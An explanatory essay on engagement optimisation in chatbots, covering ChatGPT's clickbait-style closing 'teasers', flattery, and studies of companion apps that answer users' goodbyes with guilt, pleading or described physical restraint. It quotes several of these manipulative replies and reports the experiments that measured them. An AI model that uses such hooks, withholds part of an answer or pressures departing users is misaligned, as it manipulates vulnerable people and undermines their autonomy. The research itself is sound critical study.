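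The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also unlikely to be the full explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the company's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March, a month before the update, from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

### What the leading companies say now

OpenAI says it doesn't aim for long sessions. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published the day it introduced break reminders, the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

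In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. So the company plays down one engagement signal but favors another. Unlike Chai's first reward model, tracking who returns doesn't penalize a chatbot for finishing the job. But the simulations for Ash suggest that returning doesn't prove a chatbot is useful.

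OpenAI also publishes the *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the models behind its products should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as something concrete for outsiders to examine and question. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them, faithfulness to human intent and human agency, seem to rule out trying to keep a user who wants to leave. Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which says they should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest.

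These documents are useful for judging a chatbot's behaviour, but they don't show what the companies train on. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the training rewards encouraged it. To know whether similar incentives shape a current assistant, outsiders would need to know which user signals go into its rewards, how much weight each has, and whether a small rise in returning users can decide which of two candidate versions the company releases.

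For now, the third premise is well supported for companion and character chatbots, where Chai and Meta have described their methods in detail. For general assistants, the public evidence shows that companies select for user approval and pay attention to whether users return, but not that they select for longer conversations.

### What a longer conversation costs and earns

A chatbot company pays to generate each reply, while showing the next post in a feed costs little because the post already exists.

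In Chai's experiment, choosing from eight candidate replies instead of four made conversations 7% longer but doubled the cost of generating replies, and the team stayed with four. The company also limited people who didn't pay to 70 messages a day. Its chart of conversation lengths has a spike at 70, where users used their whole day's allowance in one conversation. Chai was training its chatbot to keep people talking while also cutting some of them off, presumably because their messages cost money and the limit gave them a reason to subscribe.

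This limit weakens as replies become cheaper to generate, and companies work hard to lower that cost. In *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the first experiment, Chai's app picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. People spent more time with this mixture than with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and the mixture needed about a twentieth of the computation. By then the team's main measure of success was time spent per visiting user.

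Pricing also affects whether a company gains from longer conversations. With a flat monthly subscription, the most profitable customer renews every month and sends few messages, so the company benefits from being worth returning to but not from prolonging each visit. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says that people who get real help will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". A daily limit that users can pay to lift gives the company a reason to prolong conversations, because someone who wants to keep talking becomes a likely buyer.

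Advertising could make chatbots more like feeds, which earn more the longer people stay. OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would soon test adverts in the free version of ChatGPT. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* links this to a wider trend including Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus, and argues that the industry is "taking a page from the social media playbook".

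The essay's main example, though, is Google, which has earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001, much of it from a search engine that people usually leave once they have found what they want. A search is valuable to advertisers because it reveals what someone is about to buy. An advert beside a question about flights to Lisbon may well earn more than one placed late in a long chat about loneliness. The essay also treats hidden influence, such as a chatbot recommending a hotel because the chain paid for the mention, as a greater concern than how long people stay.

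Advertising would reward long conversations mainly if companies sold adverts by the message or by the minute, as feeds in effect do. General assistants can also earn money from short visits. Companion apps have fewer ways to do that because the conversation is the product, and people already talk longest on them.

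## What chatbots say when an answer is finished or the user is leaving

The fourth premise of the argument is that chatbots selected on engagement signals produce messages that keep users from leaving. These messages could come at the end of an answer, when the user may have no further reason to stay, or in reply to a goodbye. The best-known complaints are about how ChatGPT ends its answers, but the best experiments study goodbyes on companion apps.

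### Questions, offers and hooks

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to get a wolf cut, a shaggy haircut. If the advice depends on the person's hair, the chatbot may first ask a clarifying question, such as whether the hair is straight or curly, because it needs the reply to do what the user asked. Or it may describe the haircut in full and then offer further work, such as writing a note for the stylist. The user knows what the note would be and loses nothing by ignoring the offer.

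MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces the end of a March 2026 ChatGPT answer to a Reddit user who had asked about wolf cuts. ChatGPT finished with a hook, mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the haircut without saying what the mistake was. A warning about a common mistake belongs in advice about getting the haircut, so the user had to send another message to get part of what they had already asked for.

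The wording of a closing line doesn't always show whether it is an offer or a hook. "If you want, I can list the common mistakes" sounds like an offer, but it is a hook if the list should have been in the answer. To tell them apart, a researcher has to judge whether the answer was complete, which is much harder than counting question marks.

Researchers have often used broader categories. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (September 2025) lists "interaction padding" as a dark pattern in language models. This means wordy replies and excessive follow-up questions that prolong a conversation unnecessarily. An honest but tiresome offer of further help would count as padding, so a high rate of padding would not show that a chatbot withholds anything.

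### What questions do to a conversation

An experiment by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, suggests that clarifying questions may shorten conversations, which would mean that not every question keeps people talking. The researchers gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of each person's three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements. For example, one recommended lock would take two weeks to arrive, but the person needed it installed within one.

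People who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. They accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group, and wrote fewer requests for changes. They also felt better understood and more satisfied. The questions added two exchanges at the start, but people had less they wanted to follow up on afterward.

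Good questions should have some of this effect, since a recommendation that fits someone's preferences needs fewer changes. But people who had answered questions also accepted more of the faulty recommendations, 52% compared with 39%, and were especially likely to do so when a question had covered the faulty part of the plan. So the risk is that people stop checking too soon, which is almost the opposite of the critics' worry. However, the participants only wrote down what they would ask next and did not continue the conversation with the chatbot.

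In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in four public collections of conversations. Between 17% and 28% of the questions invited the user to think, such as "What assumptions are you making?". The rest had other purposes, including "engagement maintenance", such as "Would you like me to continue?". In WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT logs, engagement maintenance was among the largest of these other types. The logs come from older models, so they are a poor guide to how often current models ask such questions.

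Users of real chatbots wrote replies 3 to 11 words longer after a thoughtful question than after other questions, depending on the collection of conversations, but they were not consistently more likely to ask something in return. These are correlations, and people with more to say may also attract more thoughtful questions. In another part of the study, 50 people compared three responses to the same message: a direct answer, a thoughtful question and another kind of question. They most often preferred the direct answer, although the thoughtful question was more likely to make them want to explore the subject further.

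This gives a company that trains its chatbot on user approval little reason to end every reply with a question. Consistent with this, training Meta's assistant to earn hearts made it ask fewer follow-up questions.

### How ChatGPT's offers became teasers

Systrom complained in 2025 about ordinary follow-up questions. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* felt that chatbots were borrowing from social media because "every chat ends with a series of questions". Another recalled having to tell a chatbot to shut up.

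In a Reddit discussion that started on 7 March 2026, ChatGPT users complained about closing lines that read like clickbait headlines and shared examples. One offered to reveal a "life changing hack" that took three minutes. Another mentioned a "foolproof method" that fashion photographers use. According to MediaCat UK, some users reported that when they asked for the promised information, it never came or did not exist. Within two days, users had posted several guides to making ChatGPT stop writing such lines.

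OpenAI changed the behaviour nine days after the discussion began. Its *Model Release Notes* for 16 March describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". The note confirms that the teasers were real, but it doesn't explain where they came from or how common they were. "If you want" is also a normal way to begin an honest offer, so the update may have removed some useful offers along with the teasers.

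Offers have continued in later models. In *Serious Report*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, a high school teacher says GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, kept suggesting two or three next steps. The teacher had rewritten the custom instructions several times to forbid this, but the suggestions appeared even in a conversation about how to turn them off. This is one person's experience, and another forum member thought the teacher's settings or the chatbot's stored memories might be responsible. The teacher describes unwanted offers rather than hooks, since the chatbot did not hold back part of an answer.

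OpenAI's later announcements don't make clear how its current models behave. On 29 October 2026, the company updated the GPT-6 model for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, making it more concise and less flattering, and removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, has no entry between 18 March and 24 November about closing offers or teasers. OpenAI may have considered the problem solved or made further changes without announcing them.

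### Whether training produced the teasers

MediaCat UK suggests a commercial motive for the hooks, since most people use ChatGPT only lightly and more use would make it more attractive to advertisers. About 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. The article also suggests that ChatGPT may have come to produce more hooks because people in tests replied more often to answers that had them. This explanation matches the fourth premise almost word for word, but the article presents it only as a possibility. OpenAI did not answer MediaCat UK's request for comment.

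The article also links the teasers to the release of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI promoted as better at long tasks. The timing fits, but OpenAI also presented the model as reaching the result a user needs "without additional turns", which is evidence against the link.

The most useful evidence on the cause of the teasers is a small test in *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post by someone about to join Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The test was meant to show whether the teasers came from the models themselves or from the system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. Changing the system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour within minutes, with no further training.

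On ChatGPT's website, the question "How can I rake my yard?" often produced a teaser. The author then put the same question 450 times to OpenAI's GPT-5 models with no system prompt and got no teasers at all. If even one answer in a hundred had contained a teaser, the chance of seeing none in 450 would have been about 1%. The author also ran 864 trials with a standard set of test questions on eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and again found none. (An AI judge had flagged three answers, but the author read them and disagreed.)

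The timing also suggests that the teasers came from the instructions. Online posts suggest that they appeared in several ChatGPT models at once, and the author could still get ChatGPT to produce them on 16 March but not on 17 March. One change to a shared system prompt would explain this more simply than several models learning the same behavior simultaneously.

The evidence is circumstantial because the author had no access to ChatGPT's instructions. The models on the website may also have differed from those available to programmers. The author concedes that a harmless-looking instruction may have triggered a tendency the models learned in training.

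Even if the author is right, engagement signals may have contributed to the teasers. A company can try out two sets of instructions on its users, just as it tries out two models, and keep the one that brings more replies. The test makes it less likely that the models learned the teasers directly in training, but it can't show why someone at OpenAI chose the wording that produced them.

In the same test, the models also made ordinary offers to do extra work without any system prompt. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 71% of its answers, GPT-5.3 in 19%, the three Claude models in 16% to 18%, and the two Gemini models in 6% to 7%. The offers therefore seem to come from training. This doesn't mean that companies rewarded longer conversations, because the people who rate answers for them may simply like a helpful suggestion at the end.

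It is therefore still conjecture that training general assistants on engagement signals leads them to use hooks. Chai's experiments showed that people talk longer when replies are chosen by how likely the user is to continue, but the company did not report how the chosen replies ended. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model, one on whether users continue and the other on whether they got what they needed, and comparing how often each uses hooks.

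### What the benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing models, now score behaviour meant to hold on to users. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models and found what it calls "user retention" in all of them. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B had the highest rate, at 97%. *DarkBench* took one response to each question and involved no real users, so a high score doesn't show that anyone stayed longer. All 14 models are now several generations old.

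*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark, which tests models against a design code that prohibits "engagement hooks", among other things. The code defines these as any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. This definition covers more than closing lines that withhold something. Other rules cover flattery, claiming to have feelings and failing to tell a confused user that the chatbot is an AI.

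The team started from real messages in WildChat, rewrote some of them, and kept those that had led older models to break a rule. This left 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks. Of the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok 4.7 broke the rules least often, in 13.8% of checks, and Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, broke them most often, in 67.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second best, and Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.6% of checks. The open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%.

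These figures combine all the rules, so a low score can't show that a model avoids hooks. They also don't describe everyday use, because the team chose messages likely to cause trouble. The most common failures across the models were not admitting to being an AI, offering to replace human relationships, and flattery. Grok's improvement shows that a company can change this kind of behaviour quickly. More capable models did not always do better, and letting models reason longer before answering did not help.

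Opening messages also provide little evidence of what happens when someone tries to leave. Huang's team added 229 conversations of two to five exchanges and found that models broke the rules more often in these.

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations of up to 12 exchanges with a simulated user who becomes steadily more attached. They scored seven behaviours, including raising emotional matters unprompted, a category that covers showing distress when a session ends. Six of the eight models encouraged attachment significantly more when the user grew attached than when the user stayed detached.

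But distress at the end of a session is only part of one of those seven scores, so the overall result can't show how often it occurred. The study's two AI judges agreed on how the models ranked but led to opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. Models from the same company behaved much alike, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than a model's size.

### Who says goodbye to a chatbot

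*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), is the study that tests goodbyes directly. Since a user can simply close the window, the researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl".

Most conversations in three datasets contained no farewell. Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008; 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app; and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. But more than half of the longest conversations contained one.

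Longer conversations give people more chances to use one of the 60 expressions, which accounts for some of this rise. People who have talked longer may also feel more like they are talking to someone. In either case, the people who talk longest are the most likely to give the chatbot a chance to respond to their leaving.

### How companion apps reply

The team then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if it used one of six tactics, from suggesting the user was leaving too soon to refusing to let them go.

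| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, the paper's headline figure. With Flourish included, it would be 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the companion would suffer. These tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not require a long relationship with the user.

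The abstract calls these "real farewells", which could mislead, since a language model wrote the user's side and only the replies came from the real apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A possessive boyfriend character who resists a goodbye may be behaving as the user who created him intended. Some of the replies may therefore reflect what users want from a story more than what the company wants from its users.

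Chai's result in the table is some evidence against the fourth premise. Chai has the best-documented record of rewarding replies that people answer, but its app had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes among the five. If training a chatbot to keep people talking reliably produced such replies, Chai's rate would probably be among the highest. The comparison is rough, because Chai published its method in 2023 and may have changed it before the test, and it is unclear how the other companies trained their models. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative replies come from training, the developers' instructions or an unplanned side effect.

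Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its results show that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but we can't tell from one app whether the reason was its purpose, its business model or a single line in its instructions.

### What the replies do to people

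To test whether such replies work, the researchers built their own GPT-4 companion, Jessie. They recruited people online, and 1,161 of them talked to Jessie for 15 minutes. A notice then told each person that the required time was over and asked them to choose one of three farewells. Jessie answered with a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the real apps. From then on, people could press a button to end the conversation or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

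| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Further messages | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
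| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting significantly longer than the polite one, in the statistical sense. The "before you go" hook had by far the largest effect. People who received it sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got a polite goodbye, although the abstract gives the largest increase as 14 times. The ratio is so high because hardly anyone answers a polite goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook added fewer than four short messages and 82 seconds.

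Those extra messages include people's answers to whatever Jessie wrote next. In one conversation, it later wrote "Don't I matter to you at all?" and said it was afraid of being left alone. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a companion becoming clingy, not just of one sentence.

### Why people stayed

After the conversation, participants rated how angry, curious or guilty Jessie's reply made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used mediation analysis, which checks whether a tactic changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer.

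Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed longer, sent more messages and wrote more words after the "before you go" hook. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, so angry people seem to reply and then leave quickly. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. These findings come from mediation analysis, which is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings.

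The users' messages support much the same account. The team read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, 50 for each tactic. Everyone who continued after the "before you go" hook showed curiosity, often by asking what the one more thing was. Of those who continued after Jessie's message about grabbing their arm, a third objected, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Across all five tactics, 75.4% of the people who kept writing said again that they wanted to leave.

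Politeness also seems to have mattered, although the questionnaire did not cover it. In 42.8% of these conversations, people softened their exit as they might with a friend. One told Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another suggested talking again after eight in the evening, even though Jessie had just described grabbing their arm. Many people seem to feel that they can't just leave when their goodbye gets a question or a plea in reply, even from a program they have used for only 15 minutes.

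The team tested the "before you go" hook again with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population. Half talked to Jessie for 5 minutes beforehand and half for 15. The hook worked equally well in both groups, so it does not seem to depend on getting to know the companion. It made people more curious but did not change how much they expected to enjoy continuing the chat.

This result is also the nearest thing to an experiment on ChatGPT's teasers, because both kinds of message promise something and hold it back. Curiosity got people to reply to Jessie after a short conversation, so it might also get them to ask ChatGPT what mistake the stylists make. But the effect could be much larger or smaller for someone who has just received useful advice than for someone who has said goodbye.

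### What the tactics might cost a company

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a made-up companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, compared with 74 when the companion described grabbing the user and 70 when it pleaded that it needed them. People who saw either of these two replies were also more inclined to criticise the app to others and to think the company deserved to be sued.

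The "before you go" hook averaged 43, slightly below the neutral farewell, and did no significant harm on the other measures either. People recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell but did not seem to hold this against the company.

If real users react the same way, what a company measures will affect which tactics it keeps. A company that tests its chatbot on whether people return would tend to drop messages in which the companion pleads with the user or grabs them, but it would have no reason to drop the hook. A company that counts messages would have a strong reason to keep the hook. But these ratings come from people who read a few lines about a fictional app. They don't show whether someone who has used Replika for a year would leave over a needy goodbye, and some users may like to hear that a companion will miss them.

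### How far the experiments reach

The main weakness of the experiments with Jessie is that participants did not decide for themselves to leave. They said goodbye because a notice told them to, in words the researchers had written. Someone with a train to catch would probably have answered fewer messages. But the participants were also strangers to Jessie, and they had a reason to finish quickly, because they were working for a fixed fee and did not know they would get a small bonus for each extra minute. Users who have grown attached to a companion might find it much harder to leave.

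The added time is also short. Farewells appeared in roughly 12% to 23% of the conversations searched, and the five apps used a manipulative reply to 37.4% of farewells. If both rates applied to the same conversations, a user would meet such a reply in about 4% to 9% of them. Even if every such reply were a "before you go" hook and added the full 82 seconds, the average conversation would grow by about seven seconds at most. This calculation mixes data from different apps, but it would have to be a very large underestimate for replies to goodbyes to explain much of the time people spend with companions.

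Nearly all the messages in a long companion session come before the user tries to leave, so whatever keeps people there is mostly in the earlier conversation. Replies to goodbyes can still matter more than an average shows, because heavy users say goodbye more often, and a reply that brings someone back at one in the morning may do more harm than its length suggests.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the fourth premise. Some chatbots produce messages that keep people from leaving, at least for a minute or so. It is much less clear that they produce these messages because of selection on engagement signals.

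### Obstructing an exit and leaving out a cue

Infinite scroll and a companion chatbot that tries to keep a departing user talking can both make people stay longer, but they act at different points in a person's decision. Infinite scroll removes a stopping cue, which might have prompted a reader to consider leaving. Someone who types "I'm going to head off now" has already decided to leave and supplied the cue themselves, so the chatbot's attempt to keep them obstructs their exit.

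De Freitas and colleagues describe a farewell as the social equivalent of a "close app" button. A feed that promised one more picture whenever someone tried to close it would be doing what a chatbot does when it tries to delay a goodbye. A closer comparison is the pop-up that online shops show when a visitor moves to leave the page. "Confirm-shaming" is similar: the button for refusing a discount is labelled something like "No, I like paying full price". In each case the person has chosen, and the design makes the choice unpleasant or gives them a reason to reconsider.

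The obstruction is mild, since Jessie could not stop anybody from pressing the button, and people who close a companion app without saying goodbye never see the reply. The reply works through people's curiosity, annoyance and manners, whereas a hidden cancel button slows down even a customer who doesn't care what the company thinks of them.

ChatGPT's teasers fall somewhere between removing a stopping point and obstructing an exit. The end of a complete answer is a natural place to stop. A teaser leaves that stopping point in place but weakens it by giving the user a reason to continue, as a cliffhanger does at the end of a chapter. It doesn't obstruct an exit, because the user has not yet tried to leave.

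The difference also separates the fourth premise from the second. A companion can obstruct an exit only if the user has tried to leave, so clinging goodbyes are not evidence that chatbot conversations lack an endpoint. The three accounts of stopping cues do little to explain these goodbyes either. Most of the people who kept writing to Jessie knew they wanted to stop and told it so again, so a reminder to consider taking a break would not have given them a new idea.

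## Whether longer conversations are unwanted or harmful

Three-quarters of the people who kept writing to Jessie after saying goodbye told it again that they wanted to leave, so at least some of their extra time was unwanted. But they stayed only a minute or so longer. The fifth premise of the argument, that the added use is unwanted or harmful, matters most for people who talk to chatbots for hours, and the number of hours does not show whether the premise is true of them.

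### Three conversations of the same length

A company can measure the length of use from its logs, in minutes or messages. Use is unwanted when it goes beyond what the user would have chosen on reflection. It is harmful when it leaves the user or someone else worse off, whether or not the user minds.

Suppose three people each talk to a chatbot for two hours. One is a student working through a proof. The chatbot points out the gap in each attempt, she fills it, and by the end she can write out the proof alone. She would gladly do this again.

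A lonely man opens a companion app at midnight, meaning to stay ten minutes, and is still typing at 2 a.m. He wishes he had gone to sleep, so most of the two hours was unwanted. It is harder to say whether the conversation harmed him, because he will be tired at work but might otherwise have lain awake feeling worse.

Another man believes that car number plates carry messages for him, and he is testing the idea on a chatbot that calls each new example convincing. He wants every minute of the conversation, but it is seriously harming him.

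The three sessions would look identical in the company's log. Asking the users whether they regretted the time would identify the lonely man but not the man with the delusion, because the delusion affects the judgement he would use to answer. Evidence that use is unwanted therefore can't substitute for evidence that it is harmful, and a study that measures only time provides neither kind of evidence.

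### How researchers have measured unwanted use of feeds

The simplest way to find out whether longer use is unwanted is to ask people if they regret it, as in the study where a quarter of participants regretted how long they had scrolled through Facebook. But people answer after the enjoyment has ended, when only the downsides are left. Another way is to let people restrict their own future use and see whether they do, since someone who expects to stop when they want to has little reason to set a limit.

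*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment based on this principle. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook adverts and had them install Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so its figures for social media use include some ordinary browsing.

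The three economists define addiction as a combination of self-control problems, where people plan to use something less and then fail to, and habit formation, where using it today increases use later. To measure self-control problems, they gave some participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day, so people chose them before temptation arose. In this group, 89% used the tool, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

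To measure habit formation, the team paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group.

The team then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would spend 31% less time on the apps, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced, so the estimate depends on the model as well as on what people did. The time that self-control problems added varied widely, from less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 for 13%.

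The experiment may have overstated the problem because it took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when screen time was high, and because its surveys guided people through setting their limits, which probably made them set more. But it may also have understated the problem, since the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the US population. The researchers did not change the feeds themselves, so the 31% is not the share of use that infinite scroll causes.

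The experiment also shows why unwanted use and harm should be measured separately. People can use something more than they would like and still be much better off for having it. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, but they cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, after subtracting what they pay. Paying people to cut down improved their overall well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, and most of that improvement came from better concentration.

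The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Bursztyn and colleagues found that many American college students were using platforms they wished did not exist. A student may stay on such a platform because everyone else is there. This trap should be weaker for chatbots, since people mostly talk to them alone, although a student whose classmates all use one for coursework may feel similar pressure.

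### Whether anyone has measured chatbots this way

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with chatbots by letting users set limits in advance and estimating how much of their use they would rather avoid. The nearest equivalent is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

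People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Their emotional state, wider well-being and time spent working did not change significantly. The effect on loneliness is small, but surprising because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using a chatbot.

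The effect of stopping on loneliness did not depend on how much time people had been spending on AI each day, though those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. If long sessions were responsible, the heaviest users should have benefited most. These results fit the researchers' suggestion that a chatbot replaces small requests to other people, which can happen in a single exchange.

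The experiment has weaknesses that could matter for such a small effect. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants also knew how long they had given up AI for. All of them had said beforehand that they would give it up for $40 a week, so the sample excluded the people who valued it most. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, which might be a sign of habit formation, as in the social media study. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in the ChatGPT records that some participants shared.

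The evidence that some chatbot use is unwanted is mostly self-reported. In the interview study *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students said they did not want to use AI but felt powerless to avoid it. One said, "I have no other choice but to use this." They described losing control rather than enjoying themselves, and they kept using AI even though they felt ashamed of it and thought it was harming their learning.

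*Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026) comes closer to testing a limit. Students in a programming course wrote their own rules for using AI. The contracts helped most of them make better decisions, but some abandoned rules they still valued because using AI remained an easier way to get through their work. Unlike Phone Dashboard, a written contract can't block anything, and a programmer makes hundreds of small decisions a day, each a chance to break it.

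These students seem to have more trouble with repeatedly turning to the chatbot than with leaving it. A student who asks for a piece of code, gets it in thirty seconds and closes the window may still regret having asked. A stopping cue could help on a feed, where much of the unwanted time comes after the person meant to stop, but a cue at the end of a conversation would do little for someone who did not want to start it.

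Other users describe being unable to stay away from their conversations. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) collects online posts about trying to stop, including one from a person who had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot. Others had quit after noticing that their mental health was suffering. Such posts show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people without it have no reason to write them.

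### What the trials found about heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of regular chatbot use, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the trial, 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

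After adjusting for starting scores, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy or light use, so the trial's random assignment can't show that heavy use caused the difference. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

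The trial also had no group that did not use a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the month, but without such a group it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, caused the drop. The researchers can compare the effects of different voices and topics, because they assigned those at random.

The trial also included very little heavy use. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. None of them used the trial's chatbot like the lonely man who is still typing after two hours.

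People talked longer with the expressive voice than with text, averaging 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35. Yet among people who spent the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, though this advantage faded with heavier use. A feature can therefore lengthen conversations without making the average user worse off, although the difference here was only about two minutes a day.

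*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two later trials that kept conversations short and varied the chatbot's manner. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder by degrees. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

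The researchers wanted to separate liking an experience from wanting more of it, because people with addictions can keep wanting something after they have stopped liking it. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But over the weeks, people became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions.

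Wanting grew while liking fell for 23.0% of participants, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. Both grew for 45.2%. The warmer versions produced about one extra case of the first pattern for every 23 people who used them, or one for every 11 when the conversations were about personal matters.

"Wanting" here means sadness when the conversations ended, and most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People can feel this sadness without being dependent on the chatbot. Still, a month of warm conversation did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health compared with cold conversation. Kirk and colleagues' sessions lasted ten minutes at most, so attachment can grow without long sessions.

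The longest-running evidence on companion apps comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive chatbot use at the start did not by itself predict lower well-being at the follow-up. People who kept up intensive use tended to have lower well-being and also spent less time with others in person.

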